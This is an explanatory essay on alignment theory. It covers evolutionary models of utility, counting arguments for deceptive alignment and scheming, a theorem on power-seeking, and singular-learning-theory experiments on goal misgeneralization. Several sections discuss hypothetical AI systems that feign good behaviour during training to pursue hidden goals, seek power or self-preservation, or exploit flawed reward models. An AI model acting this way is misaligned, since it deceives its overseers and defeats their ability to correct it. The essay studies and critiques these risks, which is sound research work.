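Economists have made a similar argument about human preferences. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake if only descendants count in natural selection. They find that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by caring only about its expected number of descendants. They explain other tastes by arguing that real agents misjudge the consequences of their actions.

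In their model, an agent accepts or rejects one option, such as a risky meal. It succeeds, meaning that it survives to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent receives a signal about each probability and converts both signals into estimates by the same rule, φ. Success gives it a utility of 1. Accepting also gives it a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards, so y measures how much the agent likes eating for its own sake. The agent accepts when

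$$y + \varphi(s_p) - \varphi(s_q) > 0$$

Natural selection favours the value of y that makes success most likely. If Δ is the true advantage of accepting, p − q, and δ is the agent's estimate of that advantage, the best y satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

So whenever the agent is undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. A y of zero is best only if the two options are equally good on average when the agent estimates them to be equal.

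In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information. The agent takes both signals at face value.

With no taste for eating, the agent accepts whenever p exceeds the random number. When the two are equal, it is undecided and p averages 1/2. Accepting is then better than rejecting by 1/6 on average, so a taste for eating would help. With a taste of y, the agent is undecided when the random number equals p + y. This requires p to be at most 1 − y, so p averages (1 − y)/2 in these cases. Setting that average equal to 1/3 gives y = 1/3.

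The same assumptions give these probabilities of success:

| What the agent believes about q | No taste for eating | Taste of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| Correct value, 1/3 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

The result depends on the assumption that the agent must use the same rule for both signals. If natural selection could make it ignore the useless signal and believe that q is 1/3, the agent would do best with no taste for eating.

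Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that this assumption is critical and defend it by arguing that tastes evolve more easily than knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever taste works best. Evolving knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require trial and error over vastly more possibilities. A person also cannot learn the link between particular nutrients and healthy births quickly enough for it to be useful.

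The strength of an agent's taste for an action depends on more than the action's value. Courtship needs no utility of its own if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. An agent can also be right on average about two options and still benefit from disliking one, because its errors change its choice only when the decision is close. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) uses a related model in which natural selection sets the utility function and the individual chooses the action, each with only part of the relevant information. In that model too, the marginal utility of an action does not depend only on its fitness value.

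### Comparing training with natural selection

In all these models, an outer process selects what the agent values, and the agent then works out what to do. Human evolution fits this description, which is one reason people cite it as evidence about AI training. Critics attacked the comparison in the debate around Quintin Pope's essay on evolution and the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment with human aims does not.

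The main objection is that evolution and gradient descent adjust different things. Genes mostly set up a brain's reward circuitry and learning rules, and people learn their behaviour during their lives. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour. On this view, a closer parallel to evolution would be a search over reward functions that uses each candidate to train a new set of models. Singh and colleagues did essentially this in their experiments with boxes and worms.

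Someone who overeats today learned to eat in the modern environment, with reward circuitry that evolved in the ancestral one. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers moved the coin after training the network. Modern overeating is therefore not a direct example of goal misgeneralization in a trained policy.

Critics of the comparison add that evolution had no practical way to reward reproductive success within a lifetime, since descendants arrive too late and too rarely to guide learning. Developers can often score the result they want directly. They can also inspect a model and intervene as often as they like, whereas evolution made no corrections while people were learning.

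Defenders of the comparison reply that it does not need two levels. They argue that evolution would probably have produced similar failures even if it had selected behaviour directly, because many proxies fit the ancestral environment and most of them fail elsewhere. CoinRun does show that ordinary gradient descent can produce a proxy policy. However, this reply drops the argument from limits and relies instead on how many unintended objectives fit the training.

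Another reply is that the two levels can reappear inside a trained network. A network can learn some of its behaviour from its current context, without any change to its weights. If this learning is much faster than training, developers' corrections may come too late. Critics answer that learning in context is not clearly more efficient than training, and that developers can choose how often to intervene.

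The objection shows that we can't infer directly from human evolution to neural networks. In the corridor experiment, a proxy helped because the agent had to work out its behaviour from its objective using a poor model. Gradient descent could instead train a policy that searches the corridors systematically without representing novelty as a goal. If that policy kept searching when the worm was in plain view, it would still be a proxy policy, but the argument from limits would not explain why training had produced it.

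The defence of Samuelson and Swinkels' assumption is also weaker for language models than for genes, because training can teach a language model many facts. The argument from limits applies best to systems that do much of their planning or learning after training has set their weights.

### Which proxy pays, and for how long

The claim that a proxy can improve an agent's results depends little on the algorithm. It held for agents that learned by trial and error and for agents that planned with a model, and Samuelson and Swinkels derived it without specifying a learning algorithm. The agent must fall short when it pursues the true objective, and some available proxy must make up part of the shortfall. The agent at planning depth 0 met the first condition but not the second, because no reward could change its behaviour.

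Predicting *which* proxy will help requires much more knowledge of the agent. Sorg and colleagues gave one agent a location sensor that could not distinguish two squares in a dark room. The best reward penalised visits to places that the agent's model predicted badly, so the agent took the long way around the room. It ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 when it was rewarded only for eating. Rewarding novelty had helped an agent with poor memory, but this agent did better by avoiding the part of its environment that it could not model.

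The strength of the proxy matters too. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied an agent that could not eat while thirsty, although only eating contributed to its fitness. They tested 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. But only a narrow range of penalties helped. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, a figure nobody could have worked out from the fitness function alone. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer but led to lower fitness.

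A proxy that helps now may also become harmful when the agent improves. The planning-depth experiment does not test this, because Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward at each depth. Suppose instead that an agent in Samuelson and Swinkels' model keeps its taste of 1/3 for eating but learns the correct value of q. It now accepts every meal, and its probability of success falls from 0.525 to 0.500, because its taste was compensating for an error that it no longer makes.

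Further selection would favour a weaker taste and could eventually raise the probability to 0.556. Similarly, if a network's abilities improve during training, later updates can weaken a proxy that has started to reduce reward. But if developers give a finished model more time to plan, they relax one of its limits after the updates have stopped.

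## The view that most objectives that fit are unintended ones

A learner with no limits might still acquire a proxy, even though it would gain nothing from one. According to the counting argument, training will probably produce an unintended objective, because many objectives lead to high reward in training and the designers intended only one of them. Supporters apply the argument mainly to AI systems advanced enough to know that they are in training, because many more objectives then lead to high reward.

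Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that behaves well in training only so that it can get through training and pursue some other objective afterwards. During training, such a model behaves the same as one that shares the designers' objective, so he argues that inductive bias must determine which of the two models results.

An analogy that he credits to Buck Shlegeris helps explain why deceptive models might be more numerous. Suppose the Christian God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but he follows it to stay out of hell. Only one set of values is identical to God's, and few would lead someone to defer to the Bible for its own sake. But anyone who fears hell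 has Pascal's reason to follow it, whatever else they want.

In CoinRun, "go right" fitted the training levels because going right led to the coin. Pascal's love of mathematics has no such connection with the Bible, but it survives because he sees obedience as a way to protect what he cares about. If a model reasons like this, its objective can fit the training without correlating with the intended one.

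### The strict and the hazy argument

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the counting argument at length. He calls deceptively aligned models "schemers" and thinks some version of the argument underlies most other reasons for expecting them.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. Carlsmith lists three kinds of non-schemer that would get high reward: one that values gold coins, one that values something that nearly always comes with gold coins, and one that values the reward itself. Each needs a fairly specific objective, but a schemer could value almost anything beyond the episode, as long as good behaviour now would help it later. In that sense more schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

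Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doubts its last step. The most natural justification for that step assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model with high reward. Another is that training may favour some models, but since we don't know which, we treat them all as equally likely. Either way, schemers get most of the probability because there are more of them.

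Both justifications are weak if training might favour a whole class of models. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well choose a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably spread their guesses over cuisines instead of restaurants. The number of restaurants still matters somewhat, for example because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptionally good one.

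Counting arguments can also leave out how strongly a process selects. Factories build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> schemer objectives for every non-schemer objective, a ratio he admits he made up. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining objectives, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio. He believes training a model with more than a trillion parameters might involve over a million steps.

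The car factory, however, rejects arrangements that don't work, whereas a schemer works well in training. Those 100 steps can happen only if something leads the optimizer to select non-schemers, such as a difference in reward or in inductive bias. The example shows that a modest amount of selection could overcome a huge numerical advantage for schemers, but not that training selects against them.

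Carlsmith finds a looser version persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. This doesn't establish how probable scheming is. He wouldn't give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that depends on one peculiar objective.

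Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, and describes it as a move towards agnosticism about what training prefers. *Scheming AIs* puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that the model pursues goals and understands its situation. This figure is a compromise between the intuition that objectives that would motivate scheming seem very common and the intuition that scheming seems a rather specific explanation for any particular model's good performance.

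### A theorem about rearranged rewards

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that resembles the counting argument and illustrates it with a simplified game of Pac-Man that has three possible outcomes. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple.

Suppose that Pac-Man always picks the outcome with the highest utility, and that the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

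| Utility of ghost | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Pac-Man's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

He dies in two cases and survives in four. Swapping the ghost's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's turns each assignment that leads him to the ghost into one that doesn't. The four assignments produced this way are all different.

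In general, a decision-maker takes a parameter setting θ, here the three utilities, and chooses an outcome from set A or set B with some probability. The orbit of θ is all the settings that result from rearranging its entries. The decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n rearrangements that each turn every setting in the orbit that favours A into a permitted setting that favours B, and no two of them produce the same setting, even from different starting settings. Pac-Man is 2-retargetable from death to survival.

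The theorem states that, if p is the probability of choosing from a set, every orbit then satisfies

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(A \mid \theta') > p(B \mid \theta')\}$$

where # means "the number of" and θ′ ranges over the orbit. The proof is the argument about swaps. Every setting that favours A supplies n settings that favour B, and none of these coincide.

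When Turner and Tadepalli write that "most" settings favour B, they mean most settings within each orbit, regardless of how often anyone would use each one. If a designer always chose one of the two assignments that favour the ghost, Pac-Man would die every time and the theorem would still be true. The theorem bears on power because B often contains the outcomes that require an agent to stay alive and keep its options open. These outcomes are usually more numerous because a dead agent can't go on to reach any others.

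The theorem does not require the agent to be optimal. It covers any procedure whose decisions depend on the expected utility of the outcomes. It also covers a procedure that picks outcomes at random, which favours the larger set whatever the setting. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can climb down or take one of four other actions. A simple learning algorithm that tries the actions, estimates their rewards and picks the best is 4-retargetable from climbing down to the other four.

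A procedure that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities doesn't affect its choice. A learner that cannot find the alternatives isn't retargetable either. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding items elsewhere could not make it leave. A better explorer can find a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping their values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

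The theorem does not prove the counting argument, because it varies the reward and counts the decisions that follow, while the counting argument holds the reward fixed and counts the objectives that the reward fails to distinguish. To connect the theorem with trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent. They also caution that reward changes a network through its gradients and need not become what the trained network pursues.

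Turner has since become much more critical. He now counts the theorem among irrelevant counting arguments, and says he misspent thousands of hours proving such results because he had accepted the idea that reinforcement learning trains systems to maximise reward. He also thinks that counting provides almost no evidence that a language model trained on text and then lightly tuned with human feedback would become a schemer. He doesn't extend this criticism to systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents.

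### The same count applied to arithmetic

Critics of the counting argument object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function that fits the 992 examples can give any answer to the other problems, so almost every function that fits is wrong about nearly all of them. If training picked from these functions at random, the network would almost certainly get nearly all new problems wrong. In practice, such networks learn to add correctly on problems they have never seen.

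Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data, so a limit on what they can represent does not explain why training usually avoids these functions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to learn them. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5% on the same test. Ordinary training therefore reaches a good solution even though it passes through a region full of bad ones.

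The no-free-lunch theorem shows the flaw in the count. Suppose a task has four possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and training provides the answers to two of them. Four functions fit those two answers. For each remaining input, two of these functions give yes and two give no. If all four are equally likely, any prediction about an unseen input has a 50% chance of being right, whatever learning method is used.

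If every possible function is equally likely to be the true one, all learning algorithms do equally well on average on inputs they haven't seen. A learner can do better than chance only when some functions are more likely than others and its inductive bias favours the likely ones. Counting the functions that fit the training data, with equal weight for each, ignores this bias, so the count can't predict how a real network will generalise.

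Counting functions doesn't predict scheming either, because most functions that fit a model's training data would produce gibberish on other inputs. To conclude that a model will competently pursue the wrong objective, supporters of this view have to count objectives instead. As with the corner-seeking mouse, that assumes the learner carries an objective over to new situations.

Supporters can defend this choice if an objective is a real part of the network that causes its behaviour, because it would then make more sense to be uncertain about the cause than about each of its effects separately. Critics reply that a network's "goal" is only a convenient description of its behaviour. They think training is unlikely to produce a separate component that holds goals, because a general planner that can serve any goal wastes resources on abilities its task doesn't require.

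The number of objectives also depends on how finely we divide them. "Collect stamps" could count as one objective or as a separate objective for each country that issues stamps. The second way of counting adds many unintended objectives but changes nothing about the learner. Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of possible goals seems infinite and needs a measure (a rule that assigns a size to each part of the space) more than a literal count.

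### Weighting the objectives

One such measure is parameter-space volume, the share of a network's possible weight settings that produce a given behaviour. Hubinger agrees with the critics that counting functions proves nothing, but says his own argument is about the many ways to implement each function.

Suppose a toy network has 30 on-off switches. One objective requires ten of them to be in particular positions and leaves the other 20 free, while a second fixes 18 and leaves 12 free. Each switch an objective fixes halves the number of settings that produce it, so the first objective has 2<sup>20</sup> settings, about a million, and the second has 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. A setting chosen at random is therefore 256 times as likely to produce the first objective as the second.

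Description length, the length of the shortest program that specifies something, leads to the same rule. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular ten-bit program is one in 2<sup>10</sup>, and each extra bit halves that chance. This answers the objection about arithmetic, because a rule for addition has a far shorter description than a list of arbitrary answers to 100 million problems, so the weighted count favours the network that generalises.

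Suppose 100 objectives fit the training data equally well but only one is intended. Suppose also that the learner halves an objective's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it.

| Description lengths | Probability of the intended objective |
|---|---|
| All 100 objectives have the same length | 1% |
| Intended objective 10 bits, all 99 proxies 18 bits | 72% |
| One proxy 10 bits, all the others including the intended objective 18 bits | 0.3% |

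An objective with 10 bits has 256 times the weight of one with 18 bits. In the second row, the intended objective is the short one, so its probability is 256/(256 + 99), or about 72%. In the third row, a proxy is the short one and has the 72% probability, while the intended objective has 1/355, or about 0.3%. In every row, 99 of the 100 objectives are unintended, but the probability of getting the intended one ranges from 0.3% to 72%, depending on which objective is short.

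Supporters can rebuild the argument from Hubinger and colleagues' point that, among many proxies, at least one is likely to have a short description. Training could then select the simplest of the many objectives that would motivate scheming. Carlsmith accepts that this gives schemers some advantage, but he expects it to be small because a capable model has to understand honesty, reward and its designers' wishes whatever its goals are. Making one of these the model's goal adds only the complexity of pointing to a concept it already has.

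He estimates how many bits it takes to point to a concept by imagining a model with 2<sup>50</sup> of them. A 50-bit label is enough to tell them all apart, so pointing to a typical concept should take at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, those 50 bits would take up a twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. But if the learner halves an objective's weight for each bit needed to specify it, a 50-bit difference between two objectives changes the odds between them by a factor of about a quadrillion.

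The importance of 50 bits depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith mostly treats a simpler goal as a way to free parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, and 50 parameters would hardly affect the reward. The halving rule instead describes a preference for simplicity in addition to reward, and its effect depends on how strong that preference is. If the learner in the second row of the table halved the weight only once for every ten extra bits, the probability of the intended objective would fall from 72% to about 1.7%.

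Changing the programming language can also alter description lengths by up to a fixed amount, which theorists often ignore. Carlsmith isn't sure we can ignore it here, and it could easily matter in the table. If a different language added eight bits to the intended objective in the second row and nothing to the proxies, the probability would drop to 1%. He also warns against defining "simple" as "more probable", because the claim that training favours simple models would then be true by definition.

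Arguments based on parameter-space volume do not require choosing a language, because the network's architecture determines which parameter settings produce which behaviour. But nobody knows how to measure the volumes that correspond to scheming and to honesty in a large network. Turner considers volume a far better basis for such arguments than a count of functions, but a much harder one to use, since we would need to know how many ways a network can implement each behaviour. Volume also helps predict the result of training only if gradient descent tends to find solutions in proportion to their volume, which experiments would have to test.

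Other biases may favour non-schemers. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its objective and keep checking whether to stop behaving well. Carlsmith supposes that the first task takes at least ten steps in a network that can perform fewer than 10,000 in sequence, so it would use about 0.1% of the available computation. By his rough estimate, a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra computation matters more than the simpler goal, though he adds that random variation in training could outweigh both effects.

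A strong bias towards simple objectives could also give a model an objective unrelated to its training. Suppose that "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term objective for a model that had already learned how the world works. If the route that training takes made no difference, we should expect a schemer with that objective, even if its training had been entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the route. Those who find the hydrogen objective implausible are also assuming that learners tend to acquire objectives connected with their training.

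We can still use the number of unintended objectives to work out how strong a bias towards the intended one would have to be. If an objective's weight halves with each extra bit of length, the intended objective needs to be about 6.6 bits shorter than 99 equally complex proxies to have an even chance against them. Against Carlsmith's 2<sup>100</sup>, it would have to be 100 bits shorter. Whether a given network has a bias that strong, and which objective the bias favours, depends on facts about the network that we can't learn by counting objectives.

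## The view that learning trades performance against simplicity

To predict anything from the number of unintended objectives, we need to know how strongly a particular network favours simple solutions. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe over more than twenty years, is one way to work this out. The AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the set of probabilities a learner gives to the possible weights after seeing some data.

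Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced real training with an idealised Bayesian learner, proved which policies that learner favours as it sees more episodes, and then checked whether ordinary training follows the same pattern. The theorem depends on the network's parametrisation (how its weights determine its policy) but does not involve an optimizer.

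### From rewards to probabilities

Bayesian learners usually judge a setting of the weights by how probable it makes the data. Rewards aren't probabilities, so Elliott and colleagues use a rule from control theory that makes probability fall exponentially with cost. Here the cost is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. After n episodes, their "generalised posterior" is

$$p(w \mid D_n) \;\propto\; e^{-n\,G_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

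where w is a setting of the weights, D<sub>n</sub> is the record of episodes, G<sub>n</sub>(w) is the estimated regret of the policy with those weights, and φ is the prior. Suppose two settings have the same prior probability and estimated regrets of 0.10 and 0.15. After 10 episodes the better one is about 1.6 times as probable as the other. After 100 episodes it is about 148 times as probable.

Estimating regret is harder than estimating prediction error, because an agent's data depend on its own actions. An episode in which the mouse walked left reveals little about a policy that would have walked right. The estimate therefore reweights the episodes:

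$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1 g_1 + \rho_2 g_2 + \dots + \rho_n g_n}{n}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{P(\text{episode } i \mid w)}{P(\text{episode } i \mid w_i)}$$

Here g<sub>i</sub> is how far the return of episode i fell short of the best expected return, and w<sub>i</sub> is the weights that produced the episode. The ratio ρ<sub>i</sub> compares how likely the two policies were to produce that episode. If the policy under evaluation was twice as likely to produce it, the episode counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so the learner needs only the probability of each action under each policy.

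### How much room a solution has

A network usually has a whole region of weights that give nearly the same regret, and the posterior adds up the probability of all of them. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure of how quickly such a region shrinks as we demand more precision. Take a setting of the weights at the bottom of a dip in regret, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose regret is higher by at most c. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the definition compactly. As c approaches zero, the volume behaves like

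$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) includes an extra logarithmic factor, which matters less as c shrinks.

If a model has a single weight w and its regret is w², regret stays below c when w is between −√c and √c. This interval has width 2c<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is 1/2. If the regret is w⁴, the interval has width 2c<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4. When c is 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The w⁴ curve is flatter around its minimum, so the range of acceptable weights is ten times as wide at this value of c. Under the theory, a solution with a wider range counts as simpler.

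If a model's regret rises quadratically in every direction in weight space, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks usually have a lower λ, because many changes to their weights leave their behaviour the same. Regret that rose quadratically in 56 directions would give a λ of 28.

Halving c divides the volume by 2<sup>λ</sup>, so the coefficient λ is the number of bits needed to make a nearly optimal setting twice as precise. Description length, by contrast, is the number of bits needed to specify a solution from scratch.

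The same pair of curves shows why parametrisation matters. Suppose a policy depends on a single number *a*, and its regret is *a*². If the network stores *a* directly as a weight, λ is 1/2. If the network computes *a* by squaring a weight *w*, the regret is *w*⁴ and λ is 1/4. The best policy is the same in both networks, but it counts as simpler in the second. A proxy objective could therefore be simple for one architecture and complex for another.

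### When the better policy wins

The posterior probability of a region depends on both its regret and its room. Weights whose regret exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential factor makes them very improbable. The remaining weights fill a volume of roughly n<sup>−λ</sup>, and each has a factor of about e<sup>−nG</sup>, where G is the minimum. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula:

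$$F_n(U) \approx n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n$$

U is the region and w₀ is the setting with the lowest loss in it. A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability. The region's total size affects only a constant term, which the formula leaves out. This is an important difference from arguments that compare the total volumes belonging to different objectives.

The cost of regret grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore be the more probable one early on and lose to a better but more complex policy later. If the simple policy has more regret by δG and a lower coefficient by δλ, the two are equally probable at the critical sample size n*, given by

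$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

In the experiment described below, Elliott and colleagues estimated average coefficients of 28.4 for the first policy the mouse learned and 126.2 for the second. If the second policy has 0.05 less regret, the ratio is 97.8/0.05, or about 1,955, and n* is about 19,300 episodes. With a regret gap of 0.10, n* would be about 8,900, and with a gap of 0.01 it would be about 114,000.

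These figures illustrate the formula and aren't predictions from the paper. The gap is assumed, and the experiment used 9,600 episodes per gradient step, so 19,300 episodes would pass in about two steps, while the real switch took roughly a thousand steps. The critical size n* also depends on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, every regret would be ten times as large and n* would fall to about 1,400, although the best policy would be the same. The experiment used Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps and so largely cancels the effect of such a change.

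When the two policies have equal regret, there is no critical size, and the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly as n<sup>δλ</sup>. If one policy's coefficient is lower by 2, going from 100 episodes to 1,000 multiplies the odds in its favour by 100. In the original CoinRun levels, "go right" and "get the coin" both earned full reward. More levels of the same kind would therefore only increase the idealised learner's odds in favour of whichever policy had the lower coefficient in that network. The formula doesn't determine which policy that is, so someone has to measure it.

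### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese maze. The mouse moves up, down, left or right on an open 11-by-11 grid. It earns 1 if it reaches the cheese on the first step, and each further step multiplies that reward by a discount factor γ. With γ at 0.98, reaching the cheese on the tenth step earns about 0.83. A network with 15 convolutional layers, a common design for processing images, receives a picture of the grid and outputs a probability for each move. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them.

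A mixing parameter α set the share of episodes in which the cheese was placed at random on the grid. In the rest, it was in the top-left corner. With α at 0, the mouse learns to seek the corner, as earlier maze experiments had found, and with α at 1 it has no reason to treat the corner as special. At values between 0 and 1, training usually passed through distinct stages. The researchers estimated the coefficients in 25 models trained from different random starts, with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98.

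| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Towards the corner | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| To the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Within each stage, regret stayed roughly level. At each switch, it dropped quickly while the estimated coefficient rose, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases". They chose these values of α and γ because that combination gave the largest share of runs with both switches, so the table doesn't show how common the pattern is in general.

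To estimate a coefficient, the researchers repeatedly added noise to the trained weights while pulling them back towards low regret and towards their starting values. They then multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. A coefficient of 28.4 therefore means that the noise raised regret by about 0.03 on average, and one of 328.7 means a rise of about 0.33. The estimate isn't simply regret in another form, since average regret and average coefficient in the three stages did not lie on a straight line. The overall size of the weights grew steadily through training, with no steps at the switches.

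The rising coefficients are only modest evidence for the Bayesian account. Noise can disrupt a policy that responds to the cheese's position in more ways than one that ignores it, so the coefficients might rise whatever explains the order of the stages. The conditions under which the mouse skipped a stage are a better test. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the researchers never detected the corner-seeking stage, and training went straight from "up or left" to cheese-seeking. The free energy formula allows for this. With the coefficients in the table, corner-seeking is the most probable policy at some sample size only if it reduces regret by at least 48% as much as the later switch to cheese-seeking does. A higher γ reduces the penalty for delay, so replacing random wandering with a direct route gains less. A higher α makes the final switch more valuable. Both changes make corner-seeking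 less likely to meet the 48% threshold, although the coefficients may also vary with α and γ.

The timing of the first switch fits this view less well. Elliott and colleagues expect a higher α to strengthen the incentive to leave the "up or left" stage, which should make the switch happen earlier. But in the formula they fitted to the number of gradient steps before the mouse began seeking the corner, each increase of 0.1 in α delays the switch by about 69 steps. A change in the coefficients could explain the delay.

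Elliott and colleagues also re-estimated the coefficients using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker both perform perfectly in those episodes, so the score doesn't show which one training has produced. Yet the estimates often spiked or changed direction when the mouse switched from one to the other. If this pattern is reliable, developers might detect a change of objective using only situations where both objectives lead to the same behaviour. However, these estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those from the full mix of episodes.

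### What stopping early would leave

In the training run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, stopping after 2,000 of the roughly 8,100 gradient steps would have produced a corner-seeking mouse. By then, the mouse had trained on about 19 million episodes and competently pursued a different target from the final policy's, although people often assume that a partly trained policy is a rougher version of the final one.

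Its regret had also levelled off, which a designer could mistake for the end of learning. Elliott and colleagues knew that better policies existed because the grid has only 14,520 possible states, few enough for them to calculate the best return exactly. Designers of larger systems usually can't do this, so they can't easily tell a temporary plateau from the best achievable score.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, the corner-seeking mouse was losing reward in training, because the cheese was often somewhere else, and further training corrected its behavior. Going right lost no reward in the original CoinRun levels, so more training on them would not have corrected it. Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as "arguably" an example of the trade-off between regret and complexity, but their experiment directly demonstrates only the version in which following the proxy loses some reward.

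The formula also shows why a small shortfall in training may not be reassuring. Suppose a safe policy is optimal and designers accept any policy whose return is within 0.001 of it. After a million episodes, the idealised learner would favour a policy with 0.001 more regret if its coefficient were more than about 72 below the safe policy's. For comparison, the coefficients of the first two stages of the mouse's training differed by 98.

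In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had already made this argument about systems that learn from examples, with prediction error in place of regret. They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together pick out the intended behaviour as the single best solution. With finite data, training could still settle on a simpler solution that follows the specifications in most cases. They add that developers often compress finished models to run on phones or robots. Compression trades some performance for lower complexity, so it could push a model further towards the simpler solution.

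This argument holds only if the intended behaviour is more complex than the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think it probably is, because human values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine distinctions. Carlsmith's estimate suggests otherwise, because a capable model that already has the concept of what its designers want may need very little extra complexity to make that concept its goal. Neither has measured the relevant coefficients in a large language model.

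One experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite also shows that the simpler solution isn't always worse. Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. Training first approached a general method with a lower estimated coefficient. It then moved to a more complex solution that had memorised the training tasks, so stopping early would have helped.

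Elliott and colleagues suggest that the trade-off could also affect language models through their reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. A rule such as "longer answers are better" is simpler than an understanding of quality. If the rule predicts people's choices almost as well, the reward model's training may favour it, and a language model trained with that reward model will then exploit it. They also speculate that an agent trained in many environments might learn to gather resources everywhere, because a single habit could be simpler than a separate strategy for each environment.

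Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers need to understand how training data shape the structure inside a model. They acknowledge the objection that machine learning has so far advanced with almost no theory of this kind, and answer with the history of steam engines, which people built by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison supports doing the research but doesn't show that this particular theory is the right one.

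### Does a low coefficient mean a simple solution?

The best-known criticism, Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), questions whether the theory explains how networks generalise. Skalse describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials. Its parameters are arranged so that an intuitively implausible curve has a lower coefficient than a plainer one. The learner satisfies the theory's assumptions but would generalise badly. Skalse concludes that the theorems can't explain why neural networks generalise well, because they also apply to learners that don't.

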